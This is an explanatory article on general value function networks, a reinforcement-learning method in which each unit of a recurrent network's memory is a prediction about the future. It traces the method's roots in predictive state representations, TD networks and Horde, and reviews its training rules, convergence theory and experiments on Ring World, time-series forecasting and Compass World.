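# General value function networks: Martha White and colleagues on building an agent's state from predictions

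## Why an agent needs a state, and how predictions can supply one

A general value function network (GVFN) is a recurrent neural network, meaning that it has an internal memory that it updates at every time step. Each unit of a GVFN's memory holds a prediction about the future. Six researchers at the University of Alberta, including Martha White, proposed the design. In *General Value Function Networks*, Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2021) asked whether a recurrent network becomes easier to train when all or part of its memory must consist of such predictions. Their work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a robot or a program moving about a simulated grid) receives observations, picks actions and learns from what follows.

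### Partial observability and recurrent memory

In most settings, the current observation does not give the agent all the information it needs to predict or decide, a problem called partial observability. Schlegel and colleagues illustrate it with an agent in a large, empty room whose sensors reach only a few metres. In the middle of the room every reading is the same, so the agent cannot tell from its sensors how far away the wall is. After reaching a wall, it can work out its distance from that wall for some time if it keeps track of its moves. It could do this by storing its full history of observations and actions, but that history grows with every step, and the useful event may be far back in it.

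A more compact solution is an agent state: a running summary of the past, in the form of a fixed list of *n* numbers, which the agent updates at every step. Write hₜ for the history up to time *t*, sₜ for the state, and yₜ for some quantity the agent wants to predict, its target. The state is sufficient for that target when

p(yₜ | sₜ) = p(yₜ | sₜ, hₜ),

which means that for anyone who already has the state, the history adds no further information about the target. Schlegel and colleagues require this only for a limited set of targets, such as the next observation. A robot that needs to predict nothing except its own collisions can forget the colour of the floor it crossed a minute ago.

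The state also need not consist of quantities that people have defined. Many robot localisation systems start from a human description of the world and estimate positions and orientations. A recurrent network builds its state from the stream of observations and actions alone, and the resulting numbers may not correspond to any position or orientation.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) learns the rule for updating the state. At each step it combines the old state with the new information xₜ₊₁, made up of the last action and the observation that followed:

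sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ₊₁).

In the simplest version, each unit takes a weighted sum of all these inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. The network learns the weights and applies the same ones at every step.

Training is hard because a prediction at time *t* depends on the weights through every update since the beginning. The usual training method, backpropagation through time, treats the whole sequence of updates as one deep network and carries the error back through all of it. An agent that never stops would have to store its entire past to do this. Practitioners therefore stop the backward pass after *p* steps, called the truncation length, and the computation for each update grows in proportion to *p*.

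Truncation keeps the training signal from reaching inputs more than *p* steps back, although the network can still carry information for longer than that. Suppose the robot touched the wall 50 steps ago, *p* is 10, and the robot now mispredicts its next collision because its state long ago lost all trace of the contact. The error travels back through only the last ten updates, so it can't correct the one that should have recorded the wall. A larger *p* would help, but it would require more computation, and the signal can shrink to nothing or blow up on a long backward pass. Schlegel and colleagues also argue that training on a single target leaves the memory underconstrained. The network may change its state a lot just to reduce the error on one noisy outcome, and the altered weights then disturb the states at every other step.

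General value function networks train each unit of the agent's memory to make its own prediction about the future, and the agent starts to receive evidence about that prediction at the next step.

### Predictions as state, from PSRs to TD networks

The idea of using predictions as memory was by then twenty years old. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) showed that predictions of future observations, conditional on the agent's actions, can serve as the state of a dynamical system. Its predictive state representation (PSR) is built from tests, each of which is a sequence of actions together with the observations that might follow. One test might be that the robot moves forward three times and its bump sensor then fires. The state is a list of success probabilities for a set of core tests, chosen so that the probability of every other test can be computed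 from them. In the empty room, the smallest number of forward moves predicted to make the sensor fire gives the distance to the wall, so a list of such predictions holds what the robot must remember without a separate entry for distance.

Littman, Sutton and Singh argued that a state grounded in data in this way might be easier to learn and might generalise better than the standard alternative, in which a designer assumes a set of hidden states and the agent tracks the probability of each. PSRs have not been widely used, which Schlegel and colleagues attribute to complex training algorithms that work poorly in practice. In the first version of *General Value Function Networks*, Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) also pointed out that everything in a PSR's state must be the probability of some sequence of actions and observations. The state therefore cannot directly include a quantity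 such as how much light will reach the agent's sensor over the next few seconds.

Another line of work started from temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts a prediction towards the next signal plus the discounted next prediction, without waiting for the final outcome. If a forecaster puts the chance of a wet weekend at 40 per cent on Monday and 70 per cent on Tuesday, she can correct the rule behind Monday's figure without waiting for the weekend. In *TD Networks*, Sutton and Tanner (2004) describe this as "learning a guess from a guess". In earlier work both guesses were about the same quantity at different times, but Sutton and Tanner let them be about different quantities. In a TD network, node 1 might predict whether a certain observation bit will be on at the next step, and node 2 might predict node 1's value at the next step, so node 2 predicts the bit two steps ahead. The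 links that define what each node should predict form the question network. A separate answer network computes the predictions from the latest action, the latest observation and the previous predictions.

Sutton and Tanner tried this on a random walk along seven positions, with an observation bit that is on only at the two ends. They first gave the learner its position as input and compared the TD network with a Monte Carlo learner, which learns only from the actual outcome. For predictions four steps ahead, each conditional on a particular sequence of left and right moves, the TD network's root-mean-square error after 300 steps was 0.017, against 0.139 for Monte Carlo. The Monte Carlo learner gains evidence about "left, left, right, left" only when the walker makes exactly those moves, whereas the TD network learns from every move. They then hid the position, leaving only the end bit visible,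 so the network had to use its own previous predictions as memory. Over 50 runs of 250,000 steps, its errors approached zero. On other partially observable problems, Sutton and Tanner reported, TD networks did not always find complete solutions, and some problems needed a longer stretch of history among the inputs.

Neither paper tested whether predictions make a better memory than the alternatives. The predictive representation hypothesis is that they do, because a state made of predictions generalises well. Rafols, Ring and colleagues (2005) were the first to test this hypothesis explicitly, in *Using Predictive Representations to Improve Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that two situations are alike for an agent when the same actions lead to about the same results in both. Such situations get similar predictions, so what the agent learns in one carries over to the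 other. Histories lack this property because an agent can reach the same spot by many routes, and each route leaves a different record.

Rafols and colleagues ran their test on a simulated office floor with 1,696 distinct states, counting both position and orientation. The agent could turn left, turn right or advance, and it sensed only whether a wall stood directly in front of it. It had to reach a goal square from a random start in one of six rooms. The researchers put two states in the same group if every action sequence of up to *n* steps would lead to the same observation from both, and gave the agent the number of its group in place of its true state. There were 308 groups with *n* = 4 and 497 with *n* = 6. Other agents received the true state, their last *k* steps of history, or the number of a randomly formed group.

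Agents with predictive groups learned much faster than agents with the true state and came close to the best possible route. History-based agents learned more slowly than either, and the number of distinct histories they had to learn about rose steeply, reaching 10,660 at *k* = 6. When random grouping merged just 10 per cent of the states, more than 80 per cent of the agents made no progress. The benefit of predictive groups therefore came from which states they merged.

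But Rafols and colleagues computed the groups from the map, so their agents never had to learn a prediction, and the world was deterministic with a single observation bit. The result is evidence that correct predictions are useful, but it leaves open whether an agent can learn them while also depending on them. Rafols and colleagues also pointed out that in a cross-shaped room with four identical arms, no test of wall sensing can tell one arm from another. Treating the arms as the same speeds up learning when the goal is at the centre, but hinders the agent when the goal is inside one of the arms. The choice of what to predict therefore matters, because the agent can't distinguish situations in which all its predictions are the same. Sixteen years later, Schlegel and colleagues still described the evidence for the hypothesis as limited.

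### General value functions

To widen the range of questions beyond tests, the Alberta group took over a tool from reinforcement learning. An ordinary value function is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted, for an agent that follows a given policy, a rule for choosing actions. A general value function (GVF) keeps this form and replaces the reward with any signal at all. Three things define it:

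- a policy π, the behaviour the question is about;
- a cumulant *c*, the signal to add up;
- a continuation γ, a number between 0 and 1 that may change from step to step and sets how far ahead the prediction looks and when it ends.

When the agent cannot see the true state of the world, the value depends on the history. Schlegel and colleagues write it as

V(h) = E[Cₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁V(Hₜ₊₁) | Hₜ = h, Aₜ ∼ π].

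If the agent follows the policy π, the value now is the expected sum of the next cumulant and the next step's value scaled by the continuation. Expanding this recursively gives Cₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁Cₜ₊₂ + γₜ₊₁γₜ₊₂Cₜ₊₃ and so on, so a continuation of 0 ends the sum at that point. The equation also gives a TD target, because its right-hand side uses only the next signal and the next prediction.

The three functions make up the question. They fix a correct number for every history, whether or not any agent has learned it. The answer is the agent's learned estimate of that number, and it is accurate to the extent that it matches. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, who set out GVFs in this form, give the example of a player who wants to know how many more moves a game will last. The signal is 1 for every move, the sum ends when the game does, and the outcome of the game plays no part. (Their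 version has a fourth function, a terminal reward *z* paid when the prediction ends. The cumulant can absorb it by adding (1 − γ)z to the signal.)

Schlegel and colleagues explain GVFs with Compass World, a simulated grid with coloured walls. The agent can move one cell forward, turn left or turn right, and it sees only the colour of the cell directly in front of it. It sees white unless it is standing at a wall and facing it, so in the interior it cannot tell from its current observation which way it is facing.

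An agent might predict whether it will see red if it goes forward until it hits a wall. The policy is always to go forward. The cumulant is 1 when the observation is red and 0 otherwise. The continuation is 1 until a wall colour appears and 0 from then on. If the agent faces the red wall, the sum is a run of zeros followed by a single 1, so the value is 1. If it faces any other wall, the sum ends before red appears, so the value is 0. In the white interior, the right answer therefore gives the agent information about its direction that its current observation does not contain. The agent can also keep the answer up to date. Going forward leaves it unchanged, and if each wall had a single colour and the agent held an answer for each colour, a turn would move the 1 from one wall's colour to the next wall's.

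Suppose the policy and the cumulant stay the same, but the continuation is 0.9 until red appears. The value is then 1 if red comes at the next step, 0.9 if it comes at the second, and 0.9 raised to the power *k* − 1 if it comes at the *k*-th, or about 0.39 at the tenth. The same signal now gives the distance to red as well as its direction. Schlegel and colleagues interpret this version as a question about a horizon of roughly ten steps, because a process that stops with probability 0.1 at each step lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps on average. The horizon is soft, so red at the twentieth step still contributes about 0.14.

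Both questions concern an agent that always goes forward. An agent that actually behaved this way would soon be stuck against a wall, so it has to learn the answers while doing other things. Learning what would happen under one policy from data gathered while following another is called off-policy learning. TD methods suit it because they can use fragments of experience. Each forward step is evidence about the forward-going policy, whatever the agent does next. The learning rule weights each step by the probability of the action under the policy in question, divided by its probability under the agent's actual behaviour. If the agent picks among the three actions at random, a forward step gets a weight of three and a turn gets a weight of zero. The agent can therefore learn about many policies at once from a single stream of behaviour.

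### Horde and nexting

Sutton and colleagues built their system, Horde, around that possibility. It consists of many small learners, called demons, which are each responsible for one GVF and learn in parallel from whatever the robot does. Some demons predict what would happen under a fixed policy, while others learn a policy that maximises their own signal. The robot, called the Critterbot, was custom-built with three omnidirectional wheels and sensors for light, heat, infrared, magnetic fields and sound. It was sturdy enough to withstand driving into walls for hours.

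One demon learned to predict how many time steps the robot could keep driving forward before reaching an obstacle, which Sutton and colleagues chose as potentially useful for safety. Another learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning, and its prediction adapted when they moved the robot from carpet to a stand in the air and then to a wooden floor. To test off-policy learning, they had the robot spin at random for 100,000 steps, a little under three hours, while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight ended near the best achievable performance. Learning one such policy by following it took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight in turn would have taken about twice as many steps as learning them together.

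Sutton and colleagues mention running thousands of demons in real time on laptops, but the results they report in detail come from one demon or eight. Evidence on scale came from a study of "nexting", a psychologists' term for the constant small predictions that people and animals make about what they will sense next. In the conference version, *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011), the Critterbot learned 2,160 predictions at once while following the walls of a two-metre pen with a lamp on one side. The cumulants were the readings of 53 sensors and a selection of the robot's input features. Each was predicted at four constant continuations, which gave time scales of about 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. One round of predicting and learning took 55 milliseconds on a laptop, within the robot's 100-millisecond cycle. The journal version, published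 under the same title (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2014), raised the count to six thousand predictions, updated ten times a second, and added continuations that vary with the situation.

To measure accuracy, Modayil and colleagues compared the learned predictions with the best that any weighting of the same features could have achieved, computed afterwards from the logged data. For the 8-second prediction of a light sensor, the gap had nearly vanished by the end of a run of three hours and twenty minutes. This prediction rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before the robot had passed it. The predictions they sampled all used the same learning parameters and improved most in the first 30 minutes. All these predictions were only about the wall-following policy that the robot was carrying out. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) gave this limit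 as the reason for their next study.

In both robot projects, the researchers supplied the state. For nexting, it was a list of 6,065 binary features, each recording whether a sensor reading, or a pair of readings, fell within a certain range at that moment, with no history included. Modayil and colleagues note that such features limit how accurate the predictions can be, whatever the learning algorithm. In the large empty room, a robot with these features would have the same input wherever the walls were out of sensor range, so all six thousand predictions would be the same in those places, however long it trained. Horde's demons can use one another's answers in their questions, but Sutton and colleagues left predictive state representations out of the design.

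At each step, a GVFN computes a new list of predictions from the previous list, the new action and the new observation. A prediction made while the robot's sensors still reach the wall therefore helps form later predictions as the robot drives into the open. A wrong prediction also becomes an input to every prediction at the next step, so the network has to learn to make accurate predictions while using them to build its state.

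## How a general value function network is defined and trained

### The units and their targets

A GVFN computes its state with the ordinary recurrent update, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). In addition, the designer gives each unit *j* a GVF of its own. Training then pushes the unit's value, sₜ,ⱼ, towards the correct answer for the agent's history at time *t*. The target for unit *j* is

Cₜ₊₁,ⱼ + γₜ₊₁,ⱼ sₜ₊₁,ⱼ,

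which is the TD target for its GVF, with the unit's own next value as the next prediction.

Schlegel and colleagues introduce this target through a simpler idea. Suppose an engineer at a power plant wants one unit of a recurrent network to predict the water temperature ten steps ahead. She could penalise the squared difference between the unit's value and the temperature observed ten steps later. But the network could not learn from a prediction until those ten steps had passed, and a prediction 100 steps ahead would mean waiting 100 steps for a target that may be very noisy. A GVF unit has its target after one step, and the memory and computation it needs do not grow with the horizon. However, its prediction is less precise, because a discounted sum blurs exactly when something will happen.

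The agent usually needs to predict something other than the answers to these questions, such as the value of a time series 12 steps ahead. Separate layers on top of the state learn to predict this final target. In their experiments, Schlegel and colleagues trained the state only on the GVF losses, so errors on the final target changed only the upper layers. They could have added the two losses together, but they wanted to find out how useful a state made purely of predictions would be. Separating the losses protects the state from noise in the final target, but if the chosen questions leave out something the target depends on, errors on the target cannot add it to the state.

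The same GVFs can also serve as auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that affect a network through its training loss but are not part of its state. In an ordinary recurrent network with auxiliary tasks, the state can take any form that lets the output layers make the predictions, whereas the state of a GVFN consists of the predictions themselves.

### One update of Recurrent TD

Schlegel and colleagues call their basic training rule Recurrent TD. The example below uses invented numbers to show one update of a network with a single unit. The unit predicts whether a robot will bump into something if it keeps driving forward, with a continuation of 0.9. Its only input is a short-range wall sensor, which outputs 1 when it detects a wall and 0 otherwise. The new state is *a* times the old state plus *b* times the input, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4.

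| Step | Sensor | State |
|---|---|---|
| t − 3 | not needed | 0.8 |
| t − 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| t − 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| t | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| t + 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.5 |

At time *t* the robot drives forward, and it does not bump into anything. The update then has five steps:

1. Compute the new state, which is 0.5.
2. Compute the TD error, which is the target minus the earlier prediction. The cumulant is 0, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25. The prediction at time *t* was too low.
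3. Compute the importance ratio, which is the weight that off-policy learning gives to the step. The robot picks one of three actions at random, so the ratio for a forward step is 3.
4. Compute the gradient, which measures how much sₜ would change if a weight changed slightly. With a truncation length of *p* = 1, the network treats the previous state as fixed, and the gradient for *a* is 0.4. With *p* = 2, it also counts the effect of *a* on the previous state, which gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.
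5. Change the weight by the product of the step size, the ratio, the error and the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, *a* rises by 0.03 when *p* = 1 and by 0.06 when *p* = 2.

The effect of truncation is clearer for the weight *b*. The sensor gave no signal at *t* and *t* − 1, so with *p* = 1 or *p* = 2 the gradient for *b* is zero and the update does not change *b*. With *p* = 3, the gradient reaches the reading at *t* − 2, and *b* rises by about 0.019.

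The GVFN could learn from this reading earlier, because the unit already had a target when the sensor fired. Its prediction at *t* − 2 was 0.8 and its target was 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so if the robot was also driving forward at that moment, the network could adjust *b* at once, even with *p* = 1. Over many repetitions, the chain of targets carries information about later events back to earlier predictions, one step at a time.

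The network computes weight changes for each of its *n* units and adds them up. The robot must have some chance of taking every action that any of the questions' policies would take. In the simple design where each unit has its own incoming weights, an update with *p* = 1 changes only the weights of the unit with the error. A larger *p* also changes the weights of other units that fed into it.

The gradients can also be computed with real-time recurrent learning, an older method than truncated backpropagation. It updates the gradients forward in time and so needs no stored history, but the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of units. Schlegel and colleagues also describe TD(λ), a rule that needs less computation. It uses only the one-step gradient and keeps a running total of past gradients for each weight, in which older gradients count for less. The rule multiplies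 each new error by this total to update the weights, so the update also corrects predictions made in recent states.

### Composition

Composition means using one prediction as the cumulant of another. In Compass World, for example, one unit might predict whether going forward leads to the red wall. A second unit can have the policy of turning right, a continuation of 0, and the first unit's next value as its cumulant. The second unit then predicts whether the agent would see red if it turned right and then went forward.

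When every continuation is 0, a chain of such units works like the linked nodes of a TD network, and the *k*-th unit predicts the observation *k* steps ahead. Each unit gets its target after one step, which removes the long wait in the power-plant example.

Such chains can also reproduce the tests in a predictive state representation. In one such test, the agent takes action a₀, sees o₁, takes action a₁ and sees o₂. The first GVF's policy is to take a₁, its continuation is 0, and its cumulant is 1 if o₂ appears and 0 otherwise, so its value is the probability of o₂ after a₁. The second GVF's policy is to take a₀, and its continuation is also 0. In the journal paper, its cumulant is the first GVF's prediction at the next step.

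This short recipe leaves out the middle observation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that o₁ follows a₀ with probability 0.6, and that o₂ then follows a₁ with probability 0.5 if o₁ appeared and 0.25 if it did not. The test's probability should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but the second GVF averages over both cases and gives 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. Schlegel (2023) corrects this in the doctoral thesis *Leveraging Off-Policy Prediction in Recurrent Networks for Reinforcement Learning* by multiplying the cumulant by an indicator that is 1 if o₁ appears and 0 if it does not, which brings the value to 0.3. Longer tests need one more GVF for each further pair of action and observation.

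A GVFN can hold any list of PSR predictions as its state. But the methods PSR researchers developed for finding a sufficient set of tests do not carry over to GVFNs, and neither does the convenient mathematics of linear PSRs.

Composition is harder to handle when the continuations are above 0. In *Predictions Predicting Predictions* (2022), Schlegel and White worked out what a chain of *n* predictions adds up when all of them have the same constant continuation γ. In the last prediction of the chain, the original signal *k* steps ahead has the weight

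(k − 1)! / [(n − 1)! (k − n)!] × γᵏ⁻ⁿ

for *k* of at least *n*, and zero before that. With γ = 0 the only weight left is a 1 at *k* = *n*, which is the *k*-step forecast described above.

With γ = 0.9, a single prediction weights the next step most heavily. A chain of two puts the greatest weight on signals about ten steps ahead, and a chain of three on signals about twenty steps ahead. In general, the peak lies near step (n − 1)/(1 − γ) + 1, and the weights spread more widely around it as the chain grows. The possible size of the predictions grows much faster than the distance to the peak. If the signal lies between 0 and 1, the last prediction can be as large as 1/(1 − γ)ⁿ, which is 10 for one prediction, 100 for two and 1,000 for three.

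Such differences in scale are a problem when the predictions are inputs to a network, because a few large units can outweigh the rest. A designer can multiply each cumulant by 1 − γ to bring the predictions back to the scale of the signal. Schlegel and White point out that, after this scaling, the values that occur cover less of the available range as the chain gets longer.

They also simulated a signal that was 1 at every tenth step and 0 otherwise. With a constant continuation of 0.9, the predictions smoothed into something like a sine wave as the chain grew. When each sum instead ended at the pulse, the deeper predictions were highest well before the pulse and fell as it approached, because fewer steps remained to add up. A reader could easily mistake this curve for a fading memory of the last pulse, although it is a prediction of the next one. The formulas cover only constant continuations,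 and the analysis leaves out the importance ratios of off-policy learning.

### When composed predictions converge

If predictions can serve as one another's targets, they may never settle. Schlegel and colleagues study this with an idealised table that has a separate entry for each GVF and history. Their Bellman network operator, **B**, replaces every entry with its expected target, which is the expected next cumulant plus the discounted next value. It updates all the GVFs at once because a change in one may alter the cumulant of another. The correct predictions are the values that **B** leaves unchanged.

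Their main theorem states that repeated application of **B** leads to one unique set of answers from any starting point, under three assumptions:

- **No cycles.** If prediction 1 uses prediction 2 as its cumulant, prediction 2 cannot depend on prediction 1, either directly or through others.
- **Lipschitz cumulants.** When the predictions inside a cumulant change by some amount, the cumulant changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount.
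- **Contracting transitions.** For each GVF, the matrix of transition probabilities multiplied by continuations has a norm below 1, so each application of **B** shrinks any remaining error that comes from that GVF's own next value.

The proof takes the predictions in order of dependence, starting with those that use no other predictions. These converge by the usual argument for value functions. Predictions that use only these have cumulants that converge, so they converge too, and so on through the network. An earlier version by Schlegel and colleagues required each cumulant to be a weighted sum of other predictions with fixed weights. The broader condition in the journal version also covers the PSR construction above, where the weight on the earlier prediction depends on whether o₁ appeared.

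Schlegel and colleagues say the third assumption is easy to satisfy when the policy is sure to reach a point where the continuation is below 1. Taken literally, the assumption is stricter, because a single transition that is certain to happen and has a continuation of 1 gives the matrix a norm of at least 1. An agent that knows its position in the middle of Compass World makes such a transition whenever it steps forward. The values for "go forward until you reach a wall" still converge, because every sum ends at the wall, but the theorem as stated does not cover them.

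To show why cycles matter, Schlegel and colleagues use two predictions, each of which is the other's cumulant, in a world with two states. The agent stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, and both continuations are 0.95. If every entry in the table starts at 1, the expected next value of each prediction is also 1, so each new entry is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. Each further application multiplies the entries by 1.95 again, giving about 3.8 after two and close to 800 after ten. A table of zeros would be a consistent set of answers, but the iteration moves away from it.

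The example proves only that some cycles diverge, although the paper presents it as proof that the absence of cycles is necessary. Suppose each cumulant is the other prediction multiplied by a coupling weight *w*. If both values start at one, they are multiplied by *w* + 0.95 at each application. With *w* = 1, this gives the factor of 1.95 above. With *w* = 0.04, the factor is 0.99, so the values shrink towards zero despite the cycle. Banning all cycles is a simple rule that a designer can check from the questions alone, without working out whether the sizes of the weights and continuations make a particular cycle safe.

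### The projected error and Recurrent GTD

A real network has no table. It must compute every prediction from its previous predictions and the latest input, using one set of weights, and the targets that **B** produces will often be values that no choice of weights could match exactly. Schlegel and colleagues therefore measure the error only after moving the targets to the nearest values within the network's reach. They call the result the mean-squared projected Bellman network error:

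‖Π_θ **B**V_θ − V_θ‖²_d.

Here V_θ stands for all the predictions the network makes with weights θ, and **B**V_θ for their targets. The projection Π_θ replaces the targets with the closest values the network could produce if its outputs changed in a straight line as its weights changed. This only approximates the set of values the network can actually produce, and it can create extra points where training settles. The *d* means that each history counts in proportion to how often the agent's behaviour leads to it.

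The projected error is zero when Recurrent TD's weight changes average to zero, but the predictions can still be wrong. If the network has the same state after two different histories, it must give the same predictions for both, and the projected error can be zero even though the correct answers differ.

Recurrent TD ignores the effect of a weight change on the target, so it does not follow the slope of this error downhill. In the robot example, the update with *p* = 1 raised *a* from 0.5 to 0.53. If we recompute the last two states with the new weight, the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.212, but the target also rises, from 0.45 to about 0.461, so the gap shrinks only from 0.25 to about 0.249. In other cases the target can move faster than the prediction, and learning can diverge.

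Recurrent GTD, where the G stands for gradient, accounts for this movement. It adds a second set of weights, as large as the first and with its own step size, to estimate a part of the slope that the agent cannot compute from a single transition. The rule uses this estimate to subtract the effect of the moving target. It also corrects for the network's curvature, using a standard technique that avoids building the full matrix of second derivatives. Composed predictions need another term because changing the network's weights also changes the cumulant. If the second set of weights stays at zero, all these terms vanish and the rule becomes Recurrent TD.

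Even Recurrent GTD follows the true slope only approximately when gradients are cut off after *p* steps. Schlegel and colleagues found little practical difference between the two rules and used the simpler one to compare their network with other recurrent networks.

### Ring World

Schlegel and colleagues compared the two rules on Ring World, a small problem known to make TD networks diverge under their original learning rule, which carries no gradient back in time. The world has six positions in a ring, and the agent moves left or right at random. The agent observes only whether it is at position six, so the other five positions look the same. The task is to predict the next observation.

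The GVFN had ten units in two chains of five, all with a continuation of 0. In one chain the policy was always to go right, and the units predicted whether the agent would be at position six after one move, after two moves, and so on up to five. The other chain did the same for moves to the left. If all the predictions are correct and the agent is away from position six, exactly one unit in each chain has the value 1, and its place in the chain is the number of moves needed to get there. The state therefore identifies the agent's position, and a move to the right shifts the 1 down the first chain by one place.

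With *p* = 1, Recurrent TD is the same as the original TD network rule, so Schlegel and colleagues expected it to do badly. Both Recurrent TD and Recurrent GTD learned the task with *p* = 2, and their learning curves were very similar over 10 runs. One extra step of gradient was therefore enough to remove the known problem, without the added complexity of Recurrent GTD. But researchers designed Ring World to make the older rule fail, and Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that success on it does not show that Recurrent TD is safe in general. They planned to look for a problem on which Recurrent TD would fail.

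Schlegel and colleagues also trained a plain recurrent network of the same architecture, whose units could represent anything. This network too needed only *p* = 2, and it did at least as well as the GVFNs. They conclude that this particular set of questions made learning harder, even though the agent could have determined its exact position from correct answers.

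## What the experiments found

The Ring World results gave no reason to prefer a state made of predictions. Schlegel and colleagues also looked for a benefit on two forecasting problems and in Compass World, where the agent may have to remember a wall for many steps. They repeated each comparison at several truncation lengths *p* because they expected short truncation to reduce the performance of ordinary recurrent networks more.

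### Forecasting

Both forecasting problems use artificial series without noise. The Multiple Superimposed Oscillator is the sum of four sine waves:

y(t) = sin(0.2t) + sin(0.311t) + sin(0.42t) + sin(0.51t).

The Mackey-Glass series comes from an equation in which the rate of change depends on the current value and on the value 17 time units earlier:

dy/dt = 0.2 y(t − 17) / (1 + y(t − 17)¹⁰) − 0.1 y(t).

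Each series had 600,000 samples. At every sample, the network predicted the value 12 steps ahead, and it kept learning throughout. Schlegel and colleagues measured its error relative to a predictor that always gives the average of the current 10,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

The agent took no actions here, so the GVFs did not need different policies. They all had the same cumulant, a rescaled version of the series, and differed only in their continuations, evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.95. The GVFN had 32 GVFs for Mackey-Glass and 128 for the oscillator. It was compared with a simple recurrent network of the same size and two more elaborate designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), which learn gates that control what the memory keeps. Every network ran with *p* set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

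The GVFN's error hardly changed with *p*. On the oscillator, it beat the other networks throughout. On Mackey-Glass, it was ahead when *p* was small, but the ordinary networks improved as *p* grew and overtook it. From *p* = 8, the simple recurrent network learned faster and reached a lower error.

Schlegel and colleagues suggest that their questions may have suited the oscillator better than Mackey-Glass. The GVFN's recurrent units may also have contributed, because they were linear apart from a cap at −10 and 10. The oscillator is a sum of four sine waves, so a fixed weighted sum of its last eight values gives the next one exactly. Discounted sums of its future values follow the same linear rule, so linear units can in principle keep all these predictions exactly right. Mackey-Glass has no such rule, so the GVFN could only approximate the correct answers there.

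The tuning was also slightly unequal. Each competing method had 20 candidate learning rates, while the GVFN had eight for its state and eight for its output layers, which allows 64 combinations.

### Compass World

In Compass World, the networks had to predict which of five wall colours the agent would see if it went forward to a wall. The agent moved at random, taking single steps and turns, sometimes going straight to a wall and sometimes wandering for several steps, so it could spend a long time seeing only white.

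The GVFN had 40 units, eight for each colour. Schlegel and colleagues call these units terminating horizon GVFs. Each measures how far ahead its colour lies, using a constant continuation below 1 that drops to 0 when the agent sees any wall colour. If another colour lies ahead, the correct prediction is 0. Schlegel and colleagues list only seven constants for the eight units, given by 1 − 2ᵐ for *m* from −7 to −1, or from about 0.992 down to 0.5. Schlegel's thesis has the same list, so the eighth constant is unknown.

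These questions differ from the final targets only in their continuation. Once the state is correct, the colour ahead is the one whose units are above zero. The hard part is learning to keep the state correct while the agent sees only white.

Over 30 runs of a million steps, the GVFN reached almost perfect accuracy with *p* = 1. It learned noticeably faster than the other networks when *p* was small, such as 4, but this lead disappeared as *p* grew. All the networks did better with Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight. The LSTM and GRU gained most from it, while the GVFN also worked well with a constant step size.

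The simple recurrent network is the fairest comparison for the GVFN in this test. Schlegel and colleagues gave both networks a separate set of weights for each action and found that this helped both a great deal. Doing the same for the LSTM and GRU is not straightforward, so those networks received the action only as an extra input.

### The same questions as auxiliary tasks

A GVFN has an advantage over an ordinary recurrent network because its designer has already chosen which predictions are worth making. To control for this, Schlegel and colleagues gave the ordinary networks the same GVFs as auxiliary tasks. They added an output for each GVF and trained the state on the errors from these outputs as well as the errors on the final target. If the choice of predictions were all that mattered, these networks should have performed as well as the GVFN.

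In forecasting, the auxiliary tasks brought no consistent benefit across networks and series. An earlier preprint by Schlegel and colleagues, which used only a GRU for comparison, reported no benefit at all. In Compass World, the auxiliary tasks helped somewhat, but much less than building the predictions into the state.

However, the comparison changes both whether the units must be predictions and whether errors on the final target are used to train the state. Separating these effects would require an ordinary recurrent network whose state learns only from the auxiliary predictions.

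Zheng and colleagues (2021) tried a similar arrangement in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*. They generated GVFs at random and used them as auxiliary tasks for agents that played Atari games and explored 3D mazes in DeepMind Lab. The agents did about as well as agents with carefully designed auxiliary tasks. Zheng and colleagues also trained agents' state representations using only the random predictions, not reward. These agents outperformed a standard agent that trained its whole network on reward.

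A state can therefore benefit from learning only through predictions, even when its units are not predictions. This may explain some of the GVFN's lead over the auxiliary-task networks. But Zheng and colleagues did not test GVFNs, and their tasks were very different from Compass World, so their results cannot show how much of the lead it explains.

### Badly chosen questions

The GVFN's results so far depended on predictions that suited the problem, so Schlegel and colleagues repeated the Compass World experiment with four other sets, two of which they expected to work badly.

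| Network | What its units predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Terminating Horizon | Each colour ahead, discounted, ending at a wall | Low error, even with *p* = 1 |
| Horizon | The same, but without an end at the wall | Clearly worse |
| Naive | The five final targets | Learned only slowly, with *p* = 8 and Adam |
| Expert | Nine linked questions for each colour | Lower final error, but no faster |
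| Forecast | Each colour exactly 1 to 8 steps ahead | Very poor |

The problem with the Horizon network is that the correct values of its predictions differ greatly in size. An agent that faces the red wall and keeps going forward sees red forever, so the correct prediction is 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when the continuation γ is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.99.

The Naive network uses the final targets as its state. Schlegel and colleagues chose it to show that a state may contain enough information and still be too hard to learn. The network's predictions reveal which way the agent is facing only once they are accurate, but learning accurate predictions requires that information. The continuation probably adds to the difficulty. In the white interior the cumulant is 0 and the continuation is 1, so each unit's target is its own next value. If a unit's predictions are off by the same amount at every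 step, there is no error to learn from until the agent reaches a wall. With a continuation of 0.5, the target would be half the next value, and the predictions would start to improve immediately.

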